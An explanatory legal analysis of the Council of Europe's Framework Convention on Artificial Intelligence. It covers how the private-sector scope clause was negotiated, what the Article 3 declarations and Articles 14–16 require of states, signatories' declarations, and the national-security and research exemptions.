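# The Council of Europe AI Convention: does its private-sector opt-out let states ratify without new AI law?

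## The Convention and the negotiations over private companies

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention; Council of Europe Treaty Series No. 225) is the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that join must keep public-sector AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks that private-sector AI creates, but they can choose whether to do so by applying the Convention's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The second option is commonly called the private-sector opt-out. Whether a government can use it to ratify without passing a new AI law depends on a few clauses, which states spent two years negotiating.

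### Basic terms

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg with 46 member states. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries are members. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Some of its treaties, such as the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, have also spread beyond Europe, as Hoxtell (2025) notes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws on interviews about the AI negotiations.

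A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is called a signatory. It has declared that it intends to join, and it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It becomes a Party when it ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in parliament, and so accepts obligations that bind it once the treaty is in force. This Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

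A framework convention sets out general principles and leaves the detail to national law and later agreements. The preamble to the text that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted on 17 May 2024 refers to this "framework character" and leaves room for further instruments on specific issues. The duties fall on states. A company feels the Convention only through what its government does to carry it out. The substance is in five chapters:

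- Chapter II obliges Parties to keep AI activities consistent with their human rights obligations and to protect democratic processes and the rule of law.
- Chapter III contains the principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation.
- Chapter IV deals with remedies, including enough information for people to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, and a way to complain to the authorities.
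- Chapter V requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and requires each Party to consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium.
- Chapter VI governs implementation, with provisions on non-discrimination, children, people with disabilities, public consultation and digital literacy.

Article 1(2) requires each Party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the Convention. According to paragraph 17 of the Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters wanted Parties to be able to rely on new measures or on ones that predate the Convention, and considered that either approach "may be equally sufficient". For instance, a state whose discrimination law already covers automated hiring could point to that law instead of writing an AI statute.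 The measures need not be legislation, as the drafters also list guidance, case law and support for industry self-regulation. However, they expect a government to assess the risks before deciding whether its existing measures are enough.

The Explanatory Report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention, although it may help readers understand the provisions. Hoxtell adds, citing an interview, that the European Court of Human Rights could consult it. A government can therefore cite the report as good evidence of what the drafters meant, but the report does not bind a court or another Party that reads the treaty differently.

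### Who negotiated, and who was in the room

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the Convention from 2022 to March 2024. An earlier committee had done preparatory work, and its public consultation in 2021 showed disagreement about regulating the private sector directly. The 46 member states had votes in the CAI. Eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part as observers without a vote. The European Commission represented the EU.

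The EU was still writing its AI Act, which would regulate both public bodies and companies, and the European Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. According to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023.

Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also had observer status. The Explanatory Report describes them as "participating in the negotiations together with States", which is generous, because a drafting group that admitted only states wrote the text. According to the Council of Europe's report on the CAI's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the full committee made comments and proposals, and the drafting group then went through the draft and decided what to do with them.

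Accounts differ on why the states excluded NGOs. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, which relays reporting by the news site Euractiv, attributes the decision to pressure from the United States, whose signature the Council of Europe's secretariat wanted. That claim rests on anonymous sources. Government officials gave Hoxtell other reasons, which may also be true: a states-only group would work faster and speak more candidly, and negotiating positions had been leaking.

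The effect on non-governmental organisations (NGOs) is less disputed. The drafting group's documents were classified, so NGOs could not consult their members about them, and they had little time to comment on the drafts that the CAI circulated. During the talks, Müller, in *Battle in Strasbourg*, published a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations, which feared that states were weakening the treaty. Hoxtell credits NGOs with the impact assessments in Article 16, but they failed to get equal coverage of the public and private sectors, which they had requested in an open letter that ARTICLE 19 published as *EU AI Convention must not contain rights carve outs*.

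### From one rule for everyone to three options

The earliest drafts gave states no choice about whether to cover private companies. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document dated 30 June 2022 that later leaked, would have applied the Convention "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The CAI's Chair kept nearly the same words in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) of January 2023, and added a chapter on essential goods and services such as health, housing, employment and finance, whoever supplied them. Both drafts would also have required each Party to take the necessary measures "in its domestic legislation", which a government would have had trouble doing through guidance or voluntary codes.

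By July 2023 the scope clause no longer explicitly mentioned private actors. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered AI systems with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It made no distinction between public and private actors, so on its face it covered both. An asterisk marks Article 4 as a proposal by the Chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so it was not a deal that the United States later undid.

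When the committee did discuss the issue, it produced three versions of the scope clause. They appear in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued on 18 December after the second reading. The table compares them with the text that the committee finished in March 2024.

| Version | Public authorities and those acting for them | Other private actors |
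|---|---|---|
| Option A, December 2023 | The Convention applies | The Convention applies in the same way |
| Option B, December 2023 | The Convention applies | Each Party undertakes to take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" |
| Option C, December 2023 | The Convention applies, and each Party takes "all appropriate measures, including legislation" | The Convention applies, but each Party undertakes only to take steps to address risks "progressively" |
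| Final Article 3(1), March 2024 | Each Party applies the Convention | Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" in line with the Convention's object and purpose, and declares how |

The final clause derives most clearly from Option B. Both apply the full Convention to public authorities and cover companies in a separate, weaker sentence. The final wording of that sentence, "shall address risks and impacts", is firmer than Option B's promise to take appropriate steps. But Option B aimed those steps at realising the whole Convention, while under the final text a Party's action must fit the Convention's object and purpose, a much more general standard. Option C's idea of gradual progress was dropped from the treaty but partly survives in the Explanatory Report, where the drafters write that they expect states that do not apply the Convention's obligations to companies to develop their approach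 over time.

The December draft also contained the final wording of Article 1(2), including "adopt or maintain", without the square brackets that the drafters usually put around disputed text. Delegations could still have reopened it, since every provision remained subject to reservations. Even so, the CAI had largely agreed that existing measures could suffice before it agreed on whether companies were covered. If Option A had been adopted, a state could still have argued that its existing laws were sufficient for companies, but it would have had to show this for each obligation in the Convention. That is harder than showing that it addresses private-sector risks in some appropriate way.

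### Opt-in against opt-out

Negotiators described the dispute as a choice between two models. Under opt-in, the Convention would cover companies only if a state chose to include them, while under opt-out it would cover them unless a state chose to exempt them. A determined government could spare its companies under either model, but opting out would be more embarrassing because the government would have to exempt them from a human rights treaty openly, when under opt-in it could leave them out without announcing anything.

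The United States wanted coverage of the private sector to be opt-in. According to Hoxtell, it made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules on public uses of AI but not on the private sector, except for companies working on behalf of public agencies. This was largely because US negotiators did not want to get ahead of policy at home. Congress had not settled on an approach to AI regulation, and the Biden administration could use only the powers that existing law gave it. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators still wanted a treaty because they hoped to build agreement among democracies on how governments should use AI, partly with China in mind.

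American technology companies had an interest in the same outcome. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes a letter in which the Software and Information Industry Association, the Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken not to support binding requirements for the private sector. Contrary to the headline, the signatories wanted the carve-out. They objected to giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body. Hoxtell reports that industry attendance at the plenary meetings in Strasbourg fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out, even though its text covered companies. Industry representatives had concluded that the treaty would consist of general principles for governments to interpret, with no new direct obligations for companies.

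Canada, Japan and the UK backed the United States. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds Israel to the group and reports that the group threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. It also wrongly counts the UK as an observer; the UK is a member of the Council of Europe and had a vote. The other four had no vote, but this mattered little because the United States is home to the leading Western AI companies, and a treaty without its signature would have had far less reach.

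The European Commission supported opt-out. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector from potential international AI treaty* reports that the Commission thought a default exemption for companies would weaken human rights protection in the private sector and run counter to international law. Hoxtell found two further reasons: Commission officials wanted the Convention to show that companies as well as governments have responsibilities, and opt-out fitted best with the AI Act. The Commission was willing to compromise. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024) describes a compromise proposal, left out of the final text, that would have let states opt out of certain obligations for companies, but only for a limited time.

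Part of the Commission's difficulty came from EU member states. Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text. National Law Review and Hoxtell both list these eight, but Hoxtell takes the names from two earlier publications and an interview, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The countries' motive is easy to understand. The AI Act would bind companies there whatever the Convention provided, so a looser treaty would have little effect at home and might bring in the United States.

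### A clause that fits neither label

The CAI's January 2024 plenary did not resolve the matter. Akin calls the result a stalemate and says the dispute was left largely to the EU and the United States. *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*, an account from the civil society project CADE, reports that the Commission and the US delegation also negotiated the scope mainly between themselves in the final round in March. A plenary meeting was convened late in the evening to deal with contentious issues. Negotiators reached agreement on 14 March.

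Hoxtell concludes that opt-in prevailed, and the lawyers writing in National Law Review thought so too. They are right on the point that most divided the negotiators, since each Party can choose whether to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. The United States could sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

Article 3(1)(b) differs from a true opt-in, under which a state that did nothing would have no obligations concerning companies. Every Party must address the risks and impacts of private-sector AI, whichever route it takes, and Article 24 requires it to report to the other Parties on what it has done. When it signs or ratifies, it must also submit a declaration (the Article 3 declaration) stating whether it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors or take other appropriate measures. According to Hoxtell, the Commission argued for this requirement.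 It removes much of the discretion that made opt-in attractive to governments.

The clause also sets no default for a Party to opt out of, so it is not an opt-out in the negotiators' sense either. A Party can apply the Convention's obligations directly or take other appropriate measures. The text gives neither option priority and has no rule for a Party that files no declaration. A Party can also amend its declaration at any time, in either direction. The term "opt-out" has become confusing because its meaning has changed since the talks, when it referred to the stricter model that the Commission wanted. Applied to the finished treaty, "private-sector opt-out" means choosing other appropriate measures, the option that the United States and its allies fought for, and a state that chooses it still has a duty to act.

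The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) recalled in its opinion on the draft that it had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* records that PACE issued the opinion on 16 April 2024 and criticised the draft for not covering public and private actors equally. With the negotiations over, PACE called on member states to use their declarations on ratification to recognise that the Convention's principles and obligations apply in full to private actors.

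## Choosing how the Convention will cover private companies

Before it ratifies, a government must decide whether to apply the Convention's obligations to companies or to take other appropriate measures. Both choices come with conditions, and neither by itself determines whether the country needs a new law.

### What Article 3(1)(b) requires

The first of the clause's four sentences requires states to address private-sector risks that Article 3(1)(a) does not cover. A company that runs a benefits system under contract with a ministry acts on behalf of a public authority, so the whole Convention applies to that work and no declaration can change this. For other companies, the duty covers an AI system from design to retirement if the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

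The second sentence requires the Article 3 declaration. A state can wait until it ratifies to make the declaration, so a signatory that has not yet made one is not in breach. The declaration must specify how the state intends to meet its duty, but the only options are to apply Chapters II to VI directly to companies or to take "other appropriate measures". A government can choose other measures without listing any, and gives the details later, in the report that Article 24 requires within two years of its becoming a Party. A state that wants to apply only some of the five chapters to companies has to choose other measures, because direct application covers them all.

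The third sentence lets a Party amend its declaration without the other Parties' consent or a notice period, so a new government could abandon direct application by writing to the Council of Europe. Any domestic law on companies would stay in force until parliament repealed it.

The fourth sentence prevents a Party from using the clause to derogate from its other international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. How much protection this gives depends on which treaties the state has already joined.

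The case for ratifying without new legislation rests largely on paragraph 29 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. The report says that addressing risks means more than acknowledging them, but that the duty "does not necessarily require additional legislation" and that administrative and voluntary measures can count. A government could therefore rely on a regulator's guidance or an industry code, as long as the measure actually addressed the risk. But the word "necessarily" means that a state whose existing measures are too weak may still need a new law.

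In paragraph 30 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters expect Parties that choose other appropriate measures to develop their approach over time, but the paragraph sets no deadline and no consequence for a Party that doesn't. Neither paragraph is authoritative, but both carry some legal weight. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the Explanatory Report can serve as a supplementary means of interpretation under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because states negotiated it together with the treaty.

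Article 26 also limits what a government can do with the private-sector opt-out. It requires each Party to have one or more independent and impartial mechanisms, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance with the Convention. It binds every Party because it is in Chapter VII, outside the chapters that a state can decline to apply to companies. A state that chooses other appropriate measures therefore still needs a body that can judge whether those measures address private-sector risks. Stoyanova identifies a weakness in this requirement, since the drafters wanted these bodies to keep their distance from the executive and the legislature but did not mention distance from companies.

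### A bank that uses AI to decide on loans

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applicants, and its staff usually follow the score. The bank turns down an applicant, who suspects discrimination. The drafters list creditworthiness decisions among the uses whose adverse impacts could amount to human rights violations, so a Party could hardly argue that such systems are outside the Convention. The table shows what Articles 14 to 16 require under direct application and gives examples of what a state might offer instead.

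| Issue | Direct application: what the state must secure | Other appropriate measures: what it might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 14) | Records of the system and its use, available to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the applicant | Guidance from the financial regulator that asks banks to keep records of their models |
| Contesting the refusal (Article 14) | Enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed | An industry code under which banks give their main reasons |
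| Complaints (Article 14) | An effective possibility of complaining to the competent authorities | An existing financial ombudsman |
| Safeguards (Article 15) | Effective procedural guarantees, such as human review, if the system significantly affects human rights | A voluntary promise that staff will reconsider refusals on request |
| Notice (Article 15) | Efforts to ensure, as appropriate, that people know they are interacting with AI | A labelling scheme for chatbots |
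| Risk management (Article 16) | Measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use | Existing supervision of banks' models, with new guidance on discrimination |

Direct application is less demanding than it may appear from the table. The duties on documentation and procedural safeguards apply only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and the drafters leave each Party to decide which systems those are. Each Party also decides when a system has "substantially informed" a decision, so a government might exclude scores that staff are free to ignore. The notice rule covers direct interaction with AI, so it would probably apply to a chatbot that takes the loan application but not to a scoring model in the back office. Stoyanova criticises the rule because an applicant who does not know about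 the model will struggle to challenge it. She also objects to the "significant" threshold, because human rights law requires remedies for minor interferences as well as serious ones.

Direct application does not automatically require a new statute either. Articles 14 and 16 require Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the drafters explain Article 15(1) as a duty to keep existing guarantees effective when AI is involved. Some countries may already have a data protection law that entitles loan applicants to an explanation, an equality law that covers lending, and a regulator that hears complaints and supervises banks' risk management. These countries could choose direct application without passing a new law.

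The options differ in the result that the law must achieve. Under direct application, a government has to meet each obligation, so strong rules on risk management do not make up for missing rules on information. Suppose that no national law obliges banks to explain a refusal. The banks could sign a code that promises reasons, but an applicant whose bank had not signed it, or ignored it, would still lack the information that Article 14 requires. The government would probably have to legislate, unless a regulator could already impose a binding rule.

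If the same government chose other appropriate measures, it could argue that the code, the regulator's guidance and its discrimination law together address the risk, without having to show that every applicant can contest a refusal. The argument would fail if banks were plainly ignoring the code and turning people away because of their ethnicity, since the Convention's purpose is to make AI activities fully consistent with human rights. However, a parliament will rarely have such evidence when it votes on ratification.

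Stoyanova finds the two options hard to distinguish. They do overlap in means, since existing laws and administrative measures can count under both, but only direct application ties a Party to the specific results in Articles 14 to 16. She is more persuasive on the limits of direct application. She argues that harm alone does not put a state in breach of human rights law. It also matters what the state knew or should have known, whether it could have prevented the harm, and whether it was reasonable to expect it to act. On this view, a state is not responsible for every discriminatory refusal, even though the drafters' description of the Article 4 duty to protect human rights as an obligation of result might suggest that it is.

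### What states have declared

By 23 October 2026, the EU and 20 states had signed the Convention, but only three signatories had made declarations about companies. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces the texts that they submitted to the Council of Europe:

- **Norway** chose direct application when it signed on 5 September 2024. Its one-sentence declaration commits it to apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors.
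- **Ukraine** chose other appropriate measures when it signed on 15 May 2025. It promised that they would be consistent with the Convention's object and purpose, but did not name any.
- **The EU** chose direct application when it ratified on 15 May 2026. It will apply Chapters II to VI "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and added that other EU law may also contribute.

The EU's declaration is an example of direct application through an existing law, the AI Act of June 2024. But the Act is an extensive AI statute, so the example does not show that a country could rely on general legislation alone.

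The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel pressed for a weaker clause on companies, and all five signed without saying which option they would take. As of October 2026, the EU was the only signatory that had ratified.

### Objections to the clause

Most critics fear that companies will escape the Convention's obligations. About a hundred organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Reporters Without Borders, signed the European Center for Not-for-profit Law's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, dated 5 March 2024, nine days before negotiators reached agreement. They warned that letting states exclude companies from the Convention's scope would give those companies "a blank check". The final text partly meets this objection, since every Party must address private-sector risks in some way. But a state can still decline to apply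 the detailed obligations to companies, which is a large part of what the signatories wanted to prevent.

Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (11 April 2024) addresses the finished clause. Amnesty wanted the Convention to "directly apply to private actors", who lead most AI development. Taken literally, this goes beyond what the treaty does, because its duties fall on states. In practice, Amnesty was asking to make direct application compulsory.

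Amnesty recognised that even that would leave gaps. Article 14 does not specify whether the developer, the deployer or a public authority has to document an AI system. In the loan example, the bank and the firm that sold it the model could each hold the other responsible unless national law assigned the duty. Amnesty also pointed out that the AI Act does not apply to EU companies when they develop systems for export. The EU's declaration is similarly limited to companies that market or use AI within the EU.

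PACE adopted Opinion 303 on the draft treaty on 18 April 2024. Digital Watch gives the date as 16 April, but that is the date of the committee report. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* gives the vote as 66 to none. PACE warmly welcomed the treaty as a whole, but in the draft opinion its legal affairs committee had called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole".

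The committee's rapporteur, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, explained the criticism in a report to the Council of Europe's Assembly. She called the clause "à la carte" and thought it was bad for legal certainty. She would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions if the Convention covered companies by default. But she proposed no amendment, because she thought reopening the negotiations was unrealistic, and she saw the reporting duty in Article 24 as some compensation.

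The point about legal certainty is a good one, because a bank in Kyiv cannot learn from Ukraine's declaration what it will have to do. The committee was less convincing when it argued that the clause goes against states' duty to protect people from abuses by companies. The fourth sentence of Article 3(1)(b) expressly preserves such duties.

The European Data Protection Supervisor had representatives in the EU's delegation. In a statement of 11 March 2024, quoted in Ævarsdóttir's report, it warned that the Convention's general and largely declarative provisions would lead states to apply it differently. Direct application does not solve this problem, because two states that choose it can still disagree about which AI systems significantly affect human rights.

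After the Convention was adopted in May 2024, critics turned to the declarations in which states set out how they will cover private companies. In *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024), the Forum on Information and Democracy called on signatories to apply the Convention to the private sector, as PACE had already asked Council of Europe members to do. Of the two members that have made declarations, Norway chose to apply it as PACE asked, while Ukraine did not.

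Whether companies escape regulation is a separate question from whether states can ratify without passing a law. A state might cover companies fully under its existing laws, or pass a new AI law that does not apply to most of them. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions came close to addressing the second question on 14 March 2024, when it complained that the separate approach to companies included "non-binding regulation". PACE had already concluded in 2020 that voluntary self-regulation was not enough, which is hard to reconcile with the voluntary measures in paragraph 29.

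The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights proposed that the Convention oblige states to create a legal and regulatory framework protecting people from violations by public and private bodies. This would have made it much harder to ratify by relying on guidance and industry codes, but the final text does not include it. Even under her proposal, a state with good existing laws might not have needed new ones. The phrase "adopt or maintain" lets a state choose direct application without legislating, yet it attracted little criticism. Campaigners who persuade their government to choose direct application could therefore secure firmer duties towards the public without a new statute.

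### The case for leaving states a choice

The main argument for flexibility is that more states will join. According to Stoyanova, the feasibility study that preceded the negotiations gave three reasons for preferring a framework convention: detailed obligations could be premature, states would accept a general text more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Ævarsdóttir, despite her objections, agreed that a treaty for countries with different legal traditions had to leave them some discretion. Her report also quotes Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for stronger rules on the private sector. He noted that committees under the organisation's data protection and cybercrime conventions had helped make those treaties global benchmarks, and he hoped that the Conference of the Parties, which will review how the AI Convention is working, could do something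 similar.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have all signed, which supports this argument. The ratifications do not support it yet, because the EU did not need the flexibility. In a letter to Secretary of State Antony Blinken, civil society groups suggested another way to accommodate the United States. Washington could seek an exception from provisions that conflicted with US law instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. That would have preserved full coverage of companies elsewhere, but Washington would have had to defend its exemption in public.

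Even if a state applies the Convention directly to companies, its government writes the rules they must follow, and the Conference of the Parties can make only non-binding recommendations. The American industry groups' objection to an unelected European regulator therefore does not apply to the Convention. Companies have more reason to worry about the laws their own governments might pass to comply.

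### Duties under the European Convention on Human Rights

Council of Europe members that choose other appropriate measures are still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges them to protect people from harm by private persons and companies as well as by officials. These duties, called positive obligations, can require legislation. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), a man had sexually abused a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability in a privately run home. Prosecutors could not bring charges because she was unable to file the necessary complaint and Dutch law did not let her father file it for her. The European Court of Human Rights held that civil remedies were not enough and that this gap in the criminal law violated her right to respect for private life.

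This does not mean that states must legislate against every risk from AI. The Court usually lets states choose how to protect rights, and a refused loan is far less serious than a sexual assault. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the Court had decided cases on mass surveillance and facial recognition but had not ruled on harm from an AI system. Still, if a member state relied on a voluntary code and banks' AI systems discriminated against loan applicants, those applicants could try to bring a case in Strasbourg, whatever the state had declared under Article 3.

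Defenders of the clause can cite these duties as a reason not to worry about the opt-out. PACE's committee used the same case law to argue for applying the AI Convention's obligations directly to companies. Its argument has merit, because governments that must already protect people from companies give up less by doing so. That reassurance does not apply to the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Uruguay, which are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. The fourth sentence of Article 3(1)(b) holds these countries only to the international obligations they have accepted elsewhere, so people there depend more on domestic law.

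## Deciding which AI activities are exempt

Whichever option a government chooses for companies, Article 3(2) to (4) of the Convention exempts some AI activities in national security, research on systems that are not yet available for use, and national defence (Council of Europe, 2024). These exemptions apply to ministries as well as companies, so a government has to work out what they cover before it can judge whether its laws are good enough for everything else.

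### National security

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests. A state may still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The Convention does not define national security.

According to paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report, the exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, but only insofar as the activity relates to national security. If a software company builds a surveillance tool for an intelligence agency, the state does not have to apply the Convention to that work. If the company also sells the tool to supermarkets to catch shoplifters, the state must address the risks of that use. The Convention also covers ordinary law enforcement, including police work on threats to public security, unless national security interests are at stake.

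Exempt activities must still comply with other international law. The drafters mention the European Convention on Human Rights, the American Convention on Human Rights and two United Nations covenants. A security measure that interferes with human rights needs a legal basis and, where those treaties require it, must be necessary and proportionate. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) notes that the European Court of Human Rights usually applies these tests to security measures but has given governments more discretion in some cases than in others.

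### How the security wording changed

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December of that year contained four versions of the security exemption.

| Version | What it exempts | Role of international law |
|---|---|---|
| Options A and A2 | AI that protects "essential" national security interests, with foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence as examples | The exemption applies only "if" the activities comply |
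| Option B | Measures that a Party "determines are necessary" to protect its national security interests | The measures must be consistent with the Party's obligations |
| Option C | AI activities "necessary to protect essential national security interests" | A Party may restrict the Convention only "if" the activities comply |
| Final Article 3(2) | AI activities "related to the protection of" national security interests | The exemption comes "with the understanding that" the activities comply |

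Dropping "essential" matters most for activities on the edge of security work. If an intelligence agency used AI to sort job applications, the government would have had to argue under Option A that the system was protecting an essential interest. Under the final text, it only has to argue that recruitment is related to protecting national security, which is easier. The change makes little difference to the agency's core work, such as tracking foreign spies.

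The change from "if" to an "understanding" could matter more. Suppose the agency scans private messages without any legal basis, in breach of human rights law. Under Options A and A2, the state would have lost its exemption, and the Convention's rules on records, complaints and risk management would have applied to the scanning. Under the final wording this is doubtful, because an understanding reads more like a shared assumption than a condition. The drafters write in paragraph 32 that exempt activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law, but this refers to obligations that states already have. The scanning would be unlawful under either version, but a strict condition would also have brought it under the Convention's rules and given governments a reason to fix weak surveillance laws before ratifying.

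Hoxtell counts the "understanding" as a victory for civil society. It is a victory compared with the defence exemption, which does not mention international law. However, three of the four December options had made compliance a condition, so campaigners got a weaker version of what had already been proposed.

The final text is stricter than Option B in one respect, because it does not let each Party decide what is necessary. SecurityWeek objects that in times of geopolitical tension a state could define almost anything as national security. Other Parties could dispute such a claim, but the Conference of the Parties could only make recommendations.

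### Why the United States and the EU changed places

The United States, which resisted binding rules for companies, wanted the Convention to cover national security. According to Hoxtell's interviews, US officials thought national security obligations would keep out governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, unless they accepted limits on their security services. They also thought states with a good record should not set a precedent by exempting themselves. The European Commission had no mandate to include national security, and the United States eventually gave way.

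EU documents support Hoxtell's account of the Commission's position. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), a note from October 2022, shows that the zero draft covered national security and that EU governments were considering whether to leave the matter to the member states or have the EU try to keep it out of the treaty. The mandate they adopted that November, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), let the Commission negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. Its recitals describe national security as the sole responsibility of each member state.

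Babická and Giacomin go further, writing that the Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion to match the AI Act. The Act has a similar exemption. It excludes systems used exclusively for national security, whatever type of body uses them, according to the EU's ratification proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces. The EU can therefore implement the Convention through the Act without regulating intelligence agencies.

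The US side is harder to check. Stoyanova asked the CAI's secretariat about the negotiating documents and learned that states' positions are not public.

### Face recognition by police and by an intelligence service

Suppose the police use face recognition on railway station cameras to find people wanted for robbery. This is ordinary law enforcement by a public authority, so the whole Convention applies and the state's declaration about companies makes no difference. The state needs measures on records, complaints and risk management, and must consider whether this use of AI calls for a ban or moratorium.

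An intelligence service then searches the same footage for a suspected foreign agent. The state does not have to apply the Convention to that search, but it must still respect human rights law. In Europe, the search therefore needs a legal basis and must be necessary and proportionate. The police's use of the system remains covered because the exemption depends on the purpose of each activity.

A police search for a terrorism suspect is harder to classify. Paragraph 32 keeps threats to public security within the Convention unless national security is also at stake, and terrorism can threaten both. Before the final round of talks, AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI* warned that governments could apply the vague term "national security" to face recognition in public spaces, border protection and the scanning of social media profiles. The Explanatory Report makes it difficult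 to use the term that way in a robbery case, but leaves more room to do so in counter-terrorism and at borders. A parliament could reasonably ask who will decide that a search is exempt, and whether the police must record their reasons.

### Objections to the security exemption

NGOs opposed a blanket exemption before the wording was final. EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* reports on a July 2023 letter in which NGOs asked negotiators not to exclude all AI for national security or defence. In April 2024, Amnesty International proposed that states assess exceptions case by case. Each exception would need a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and would have to be necessary and proportionate.

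The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) wanted something close to Option C. Its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) proposed letting a Party restrict the Convention only for activities "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". The rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), wrote in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* that she could not accept a full exemption for national security. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty without PACE's proposed change.

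CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from the body that represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe, argues that the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind non-European Parties. It is responding to the common argument that human rights law applies to security services anyway. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel are all parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also limits what states may do in the name of security but has no court of its own.

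Even in Europe, the reply only partly answers the objection. Someone who suspects unlawful AI surveillance can rely on the right to privacy, but the exemption removes the AI Convention's more specific duties to document systems and assess their risks. Secrecy may be a good reason not to tell a suspect about a search, but it is a poor reason not to check how often the system identifies the wrong person. Amnesty's test would have required governments to justify each of these omissions, which the final text does not do.

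### Research and development

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that tests a face recognition model on photos of paid volunteers would normally be exempt. If it tests the model on commuters without their knowledge, the Convention applies, even if the laboratory calls the test a pilot.

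Exempt researchers must still comply with human rights law, national law and the ethical and professional standards of science. Article 13, on safe innovation, and Article 25(2), under which Parties share information about risks, also continue to apply.

The exemption is partly temporary for systems that reach users. Under paragraph 34, these systems should in principle comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". For example, a state could not ignore bias in a hiring system just because the developer introduced it before release.

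Amnesty wanted the Convention to clearly cover research, from the first idea through design and testing. It feared that developers would otherwise create systems that violate rights by design, or deploy harmful ones and call it testing. It cited a United Nations report on the experimental use of new technologies on migrants and refugees at borders. Government officials told Hoxtell that detailed rules on research could stifle innovation, and that the treaty should focus on the use of AI, where the risks materialise.

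The final text gives each side part of what it wanted. A border agency cannot avoid the Convention by calling its use of AI on asylum seekers a test, because such a test clearly could interfere with their rights. But Amnesty is right that the text does not explain how to assess whether a test could interfere with rights, and only the developer may know enough about an experiment to judge. The officials' argument is also weaker for systems that developers never release, because the later check on their design may never happen.

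### An unreleased model in internal use

If a company trains a model that its own staff use every day but does not offer it to customers, it is unclear whether the company has "made available" the model for use. The text does not limit the phrase to customers or the public, so giving employees access could be enough. But paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report lists "supply/making the systems available for use" separately from deployment, which suggests that a developer makes a system available by supplying it to someone else. Paragraphs 33 to 35 of the report, which deal with the research exemption, do not define the phrase.

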